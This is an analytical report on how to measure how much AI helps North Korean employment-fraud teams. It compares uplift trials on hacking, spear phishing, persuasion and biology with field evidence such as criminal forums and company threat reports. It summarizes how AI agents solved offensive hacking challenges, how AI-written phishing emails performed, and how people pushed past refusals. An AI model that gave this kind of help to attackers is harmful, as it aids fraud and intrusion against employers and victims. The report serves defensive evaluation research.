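Multiplying effects estimated in separate experiments also compounds their errors. If AI help with writing raises offers by 0 to 8%, and AI help in interviews changes the pass rate from 53% to anywhere between 25% and 73%, a team would get between 0.47 and 1.49 times as many offers per application as it would without AI. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty in the interview estimate, which is based on 37 mock interviews with an old model.

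Estimates that cover the same help shouldn't be multiplied together. The 5.2% gain in replies and the 8% gain in hires both come from better-written applications, so multiplying them would count some of the benefit twice.

Neither study shows how many more applications a team can send with a chatbot, because the résumé tool corrected text that people had already written and the freelance site capped the number of bids they could make. This is the biggest omission, and the number of applications is where the field evidence for an effect of AI is strongest.

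## How uplift evaluations compare with the field evidence

An uplift evaluation measures how much AI helps people with a harmful task, or a harmless substitute for one, whereas experiments on honest workers measure its effect on ordinary tasks, such as writing a résumé. Researchers randomly give some participants an AI model and leave the rest with ordinary tools, usually the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, judges score the results, and the difference between the two groups' scores is the uplift. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar in other ways.

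Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind on employment fraud. The closest trials are about hacking, phishing (messages that trick people into opening a link or giving up a password), persuasion and biology.

### Tests of people and tests of models

Many published results come from tests with no human participants. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models have since significantly exceeded that trend.

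A test like this measures what a model can do, which may differ from how much it helps the person using it. An expert gains little from a model that can only do what the expert already can, and a beginner may not know how to use it well. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish separate scores for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI.

Two studies by the research institute RAND show how far these scores can diverge. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Most of the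 estimates were not statistically significant.

Four weeks after that trial was published, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of the same challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with newer models. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. The test had no human control group, but people in the earlier trial almost never completed the harder challenges unaided. The uplift for a novice who can install the agent is therefore very large, and the trial's estimate was out of date within weeks.

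Half of the trial participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up questions. North Korean teams committing employment fraud probably meet fewer refusals, because a request to improve a résumé or fix a website looks the same whether an honest worker or a fraudulent one makes it.

### Phishing and persuasion

Phishing is the most similar of these crimes to a false job application, since both depend on a stranger believing a message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 participants in four groups and counted how many clicked a link.

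| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The measured uplift depends almost entirely on which emails the AI emails are compared with. Their click rate was 4.5 times that of the arbitrary emails but no higher than that of the experts' emails. A North Korean team with templates and a fluent colleague would write emails somewhere between those two in quality, so AI may help it more by saving labour than by winning extra replies. Each group had only about 25 people, so a single click changed its rate by about four percentage points, and the study was too small to show whether human help improved the AI emails.

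Newer studies had similar results. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that came from inside the organisation worked as well as those written by communications professionals. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found personalised AI emails less suspicious than samples of real phishing. However, they were rating emails for a study, not deciding whether to click on one in a busy inbox.

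Even getting a click is a much smaller success than getting hired. It is like getting a recruiter's first reply, after which a false applicant still has to pass interviews and identity checks.

Persuasion trials come closer to an interview because they involve a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In text chats about British policies, AI models shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

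These experiments compare AI with people, so they don't measure how much AI improves a person's own performance. They are more relevant to a team choosing between a chatbot and a paid helper. Much of the AI's advantage came from writing longer replies faster. It averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

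A spoken interview imposes a similar limit, because a candidate who reads out AI answers can say only as much as anyone else. He would probably lose most of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but he could keep more of it in written messages to recruiters and coworkers.

AI's effect on participants' political views also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. Fading matters little for a job offer, which an employer may make within days, but it matters more for keeping the job, when colleagues see the worker's code every week and don't have to rely on what he said about himself.

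They also found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied. If the same is true in interviews, seeming honest is very little evidence that a candidate is honest, and checking a few of his claims with a former employer would be more useful.

### Planning and doing in biology trials

The biology trials are useful here because they compare AI's help with written work and its help with physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based questions and coding. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly 3.4 times. The paper gives a higher figure, 4.16 times, apparently because it compares odds rather than percentages. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports a similar result from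 the AI Security Institute, which found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus.

The effect was much smaller in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks. Four of the 77 with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

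More members of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but this didn't lead to more finished projects. An AI company that saw only the early steps could have concluded that AI was helping a great deal. A company could make the same mistake about employment fraud if it sees many polished résumés but can't see how many employers reject them.

By the same logic, AI should help employment fraud most with text and least with physical steps such as receiving a laptop or attending a fingerprint check. The comparison doesn't hold for the daily work, because programming is done on a computer and an AI agent can do some of it directly.

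Experts also overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. Before the results came out, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. Participants' opinions were no more reliable. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became surer that it would have helped. Estimates of how much AI has helped the IT worker scheme could also be too high if they rely on expert judgement or the workers' own enthusiasm.

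### What AI companies test for

The companies' own trials have focused on weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the human-participant trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of 50 experts and 50 students, GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, which was not statistically significant. In a later trial, people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it.

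In late 2025, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no separate category for employment fraud. These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for before it releases a model, and they focused on weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind also had a category for harmful manipulation, which is the closest to fraud. The companies revise their frameworks often, so the current versions may differ.

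A system card, the report that a company publishes with a new model, might still include tests on scams. The share of fraudulent requests that the model refused is a measure of its safeguards. To measure uplift, the tests would have to compare people's results with and without the model.

Anthropic has given fraud more attention in its investigations than in its public capability tests. Its September 2026 threat report covers scams and fraud as one of seven kinds of harm. But the new evaluations Anthropic developed alongside the report measure how well models can locate people from fragments of information and help engineer conventional weapons.

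### Strengths and weaknesses of each kind of evidence

| | Uplift trials | Field evidence on the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who is studied | Volunteers, often novices or students | State-controlled workers, their managers and the people they hire |
| Baseline | A random group with ordinary tools | An estimate of what the same team would have done |
| Outcome | Clicks, ratings, donations or completed tasks | Interviews, jobs, pay or seized laptops |
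| Duration | Minutes to eight weeks | Months to years |
| Defender's response | Usually none | Employers, banks and police change their methods |
| Selection | People who volunteer and stay to the end | Workers and accounts that somebody detected |
| Repeatability | Others can run the same test again | A raid or an account ban happens once |

The trials' great advantage is their baseline, but researchers have to choose it well. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask for help. That suits studying a lone beginner, but the control group in a study of employment fraud should be free to ask colleagues or hire freelancers, as a real team could.

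Trials are weakest at measuring how defenders respond. Sperisen and colleagues warn that their challenges had no active defenders to notice and stop an attack, and they want future tests to include some. In a trial of employment fraud, the defenders would be interviewers and security staff who know about the scheme and can change their questions when candidates begin to sound alike. A trial whose interviewers had never heard of the scheme would probably overstate how many jobs AI can help fraudulent candidates win today.

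Being able to repeat a trial matters more as models improve, because researchers can give a new model last year's tasks and see what has changed. Field evidence doesn't allow the same comparison, since researchers can't rerun the applications Christina Chapman's workers made for 311 jobs to test a better chatbot.

### How a trial could misjudge employment fraud

Suppose researchers ask programmers with limited English to apply for jobs at companies that have agreed to take part. In this invented example, the programmers without AI get 10 offers per 1,000 applications and those with AI get 20. The trial ends at the offer, as most practical designs would, so it leaves out identity checks and laptop hosting.

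| What happens after the offer | Jobs without AI | Jobs with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every offer becomes a job | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| Identity checks stop half of each group | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| Identity checks stop half of those without AI and 70% of those with it | 5 | 6 | 1.2 times |
| Identity checks stop half of each group, and the team can host only six laptops | 5 | 6 | 1.2 times |

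Leaving out a stage doesn't always change the ratio. If identity checks stop the same share of both groups, AI still doubles the number of jobs, though it adds five instead of ten. The trial overstates the ratio only if candidates who used AI fail the later checks more often, or if a fixed limit such as laptop space prevents the team from using all its offers. Candidates who used AI could fail more often if, for example, their altered photos don't match their faces in a live check.

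A trial could also understate uplift because each participant might take only one interview, whereas the false identities that Okta tracked averaged about 50 first interviews each. Suppose AI raises a candidate's chance of an offer from 5% to 6% in their first interview. Suppose also that after 20 interviews, the chance is 7% for candidates who practised without AI and 10% for those who used it to review their mistakes. The uplift would then have grown from 1.2 to about 1.4 times. Practice may not have this effect, though. In the laboratory trial, the participants who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the one task on which the researchers could test this.

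Teams can also combine models. The Chinese dating-app studio that Anthropic investigated used three models for different jobs. A company that tests only its own chatbot would miss any benefit from combining them. Independent trials can avoid this problem. In the laboratory trial, participants could switch freely between models from three companies.

A trial of people working alone could overestimate how much AI helps a team, because colleagues' help leaves less for AI to add. It could also underestimate the effect, because a manager who finds a good way to use AI can teach it to 20 workers.

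### What cybercriminals say to one another

Independent field evidence on AI and crime is rare. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from forums where cybercriminals talk and trade. They found 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They read more than 3,000 closely and later added a smaller sample that runs to July 2026.

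The paper's title refers to two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", AI agents run most of a criminal business, and one person can buy a packaged system that does the work of a whole gang. In "vibercrime", chatbots help people write code, but criminal businesses otherwise change little. The researchers found some modest signs of both. AI mostly saved time for people who could already program, and beginners still did better with ready-made scripts. It had made more difference in work that criminals had already automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

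Forum users began using Claude widely for programming in January 2026, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Many then announced finished projects and complained that they couldn't make money from them. AI had helped them write software, but it hadn't raised their income.

AI companies describe a much bigger change. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Hughes and colleagues are sceptical of such accounts in general, because companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. They also found few people selling AI-based tools and guides on the forums, and argue that there would be many if AI had given criminals large gains.

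Both accounts could be right about the people they cover. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, while the forum study covers ordinary members of open forums and leaves out state hackers, organised crime groups and invitation-only communities. Successful criminals also have good reason not to share their methods. The argument about missing guides is especially weak for North Korea, whose teams can learn from their managers and don't need to buy advice from strangers.

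The researchers also showed that searching for AI can easily exaggerate its importance. They had a language model pick out threads about programming with AI. On their own, these threads gave a "wholly misleading" picture compared with a random sample, in which other uses of AI were far more common. AI companies' records have a similar bias because they leave out people who work without AI.

Users in the forum study complained in late 2025 that AI had flooded freelance web development with competitors and that they could no longer find clients. This could help explain the falling earnings of the Beijing cell in GitLab's files, because AI may have made its members more productive while reducing what clients would pay for their work. The forum study can't show how much AI has helped the IT worker scheme.

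In the other finding, some people who run romance scams said that automated messages had made their targets more suspicious and that contact with a real person had become more valuable. Employers who have seen many AI-written applications might react the same way, which would make a stand-in who can appear on camera more valuable.

### Grading how far an operation got

In its discussion of biological weapons, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluations provide evidence of capability but can't show that anyone would use it in the real world. AI's use in employment fraud is well documented, but its capability there hasn't been tested.

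Anthropic has also tried to grade what its users achieved. For some of the weapons projects in its September report, it used Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-step engineering scale that runs from a basic idea to a system that has worked in real operations. In one of these projects, Russian freelancers tried to build a drone swarm with Claude's help. They had tested software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, so they were past the planning stage but well short of a working weapon.

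A grade like this measures progress rather than uplift. Anthropic notes that the people behind these projects already had expertise and access to hardware. A cell in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed. Even if it had succeeded, an investigator would have to ask how far the cell would have gotten with human programmers instead of Claude.

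Anthropic rates propaganda on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how widely the material spreads. A French advertising company used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Anthropic put the campaign in only the second category because hardly any real readers responded, so the number of articles would have been a very poor measure of the harm.

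Investigators could grade employment fraud in a similar way, by whether a false applicant has applied, been interviewed, received an offer, started work or kept the job for six months. AI companies' records would cover only some of these steps, so investigators would need employers' records for the rest. They would then have to compare the grades with those of similar applicants who didn't use AI.

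### Using each kind of evidence to correct the other

A trial can supply the missing comparison, and field evidence can show whether the trial resembles the real scheme. The steps below use an invented example of a team that, with AI's help, wins 40 offers from 1,000 interviews.

1. Choose an outcome that both kinds of evidence measure. Here it is the share of interviews that lead to an offer, which is 4% for this team. A trial that measured how convincing people found a cover letter wouldn't be a suitable match.

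2. Take the ratio from the trial and the actual rate from the field. Suppose a trial finds that AI multiplies the offer rate by 1.5, with a range of 0.9 to 2.5. The team would then have won about 27 offers without AI, with a range of 16 to 44. The trial's own offer rates may be much higher than 4% because its interviewers were less suspicious, but the ratio could still be about right.

3. Use field records to correct the baseline. Suppose the team's worksheets show that a fluent colleague, whom AI doesn't help, took half of the interviews and won 20 of the offers. AI could have affected only the other 20, which would have been about 13 without it. The team would have won 33 offers in total, so the uplift falls from 1.5 to 1.2 times.

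4. Add the limits that the trial left out. If the team can host only 30 more laptops, it fills all 30 places with or without AI, and the only gain is in labour: 750 interviews instead of 900.

5. Test the estimate on records that played no part in making it. If the uplift is 1.2 times, the offer rate should have risen from 3.3% to 4% when the team adopted AI, provided nothing else changed. An investigator would need about 12,500 interviews from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Okta's whole sample has about 6,500. A doubling from 2% to 4% would take only about 1,100 interviews in each period, so real records could expose a large error in the estimate but probably not a small one.

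6. Use any disagreement to design the next trial. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For a team that has spare laptop space but fails most of its interviews, that means a trial of interviews. The participants should work in teams for several weeks, the control group should have money to hire help, and the interviewers should know about the scheme.

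7. Give the trial's tasks to each important new model on its own. If a model can suddenly do work that defeated people with older models, as happened with RAND's hacking challenges, the old ratio no longer describes what a team can do with AI. Researchers should then repeat the human trial before anyone uses its result in another estimate.
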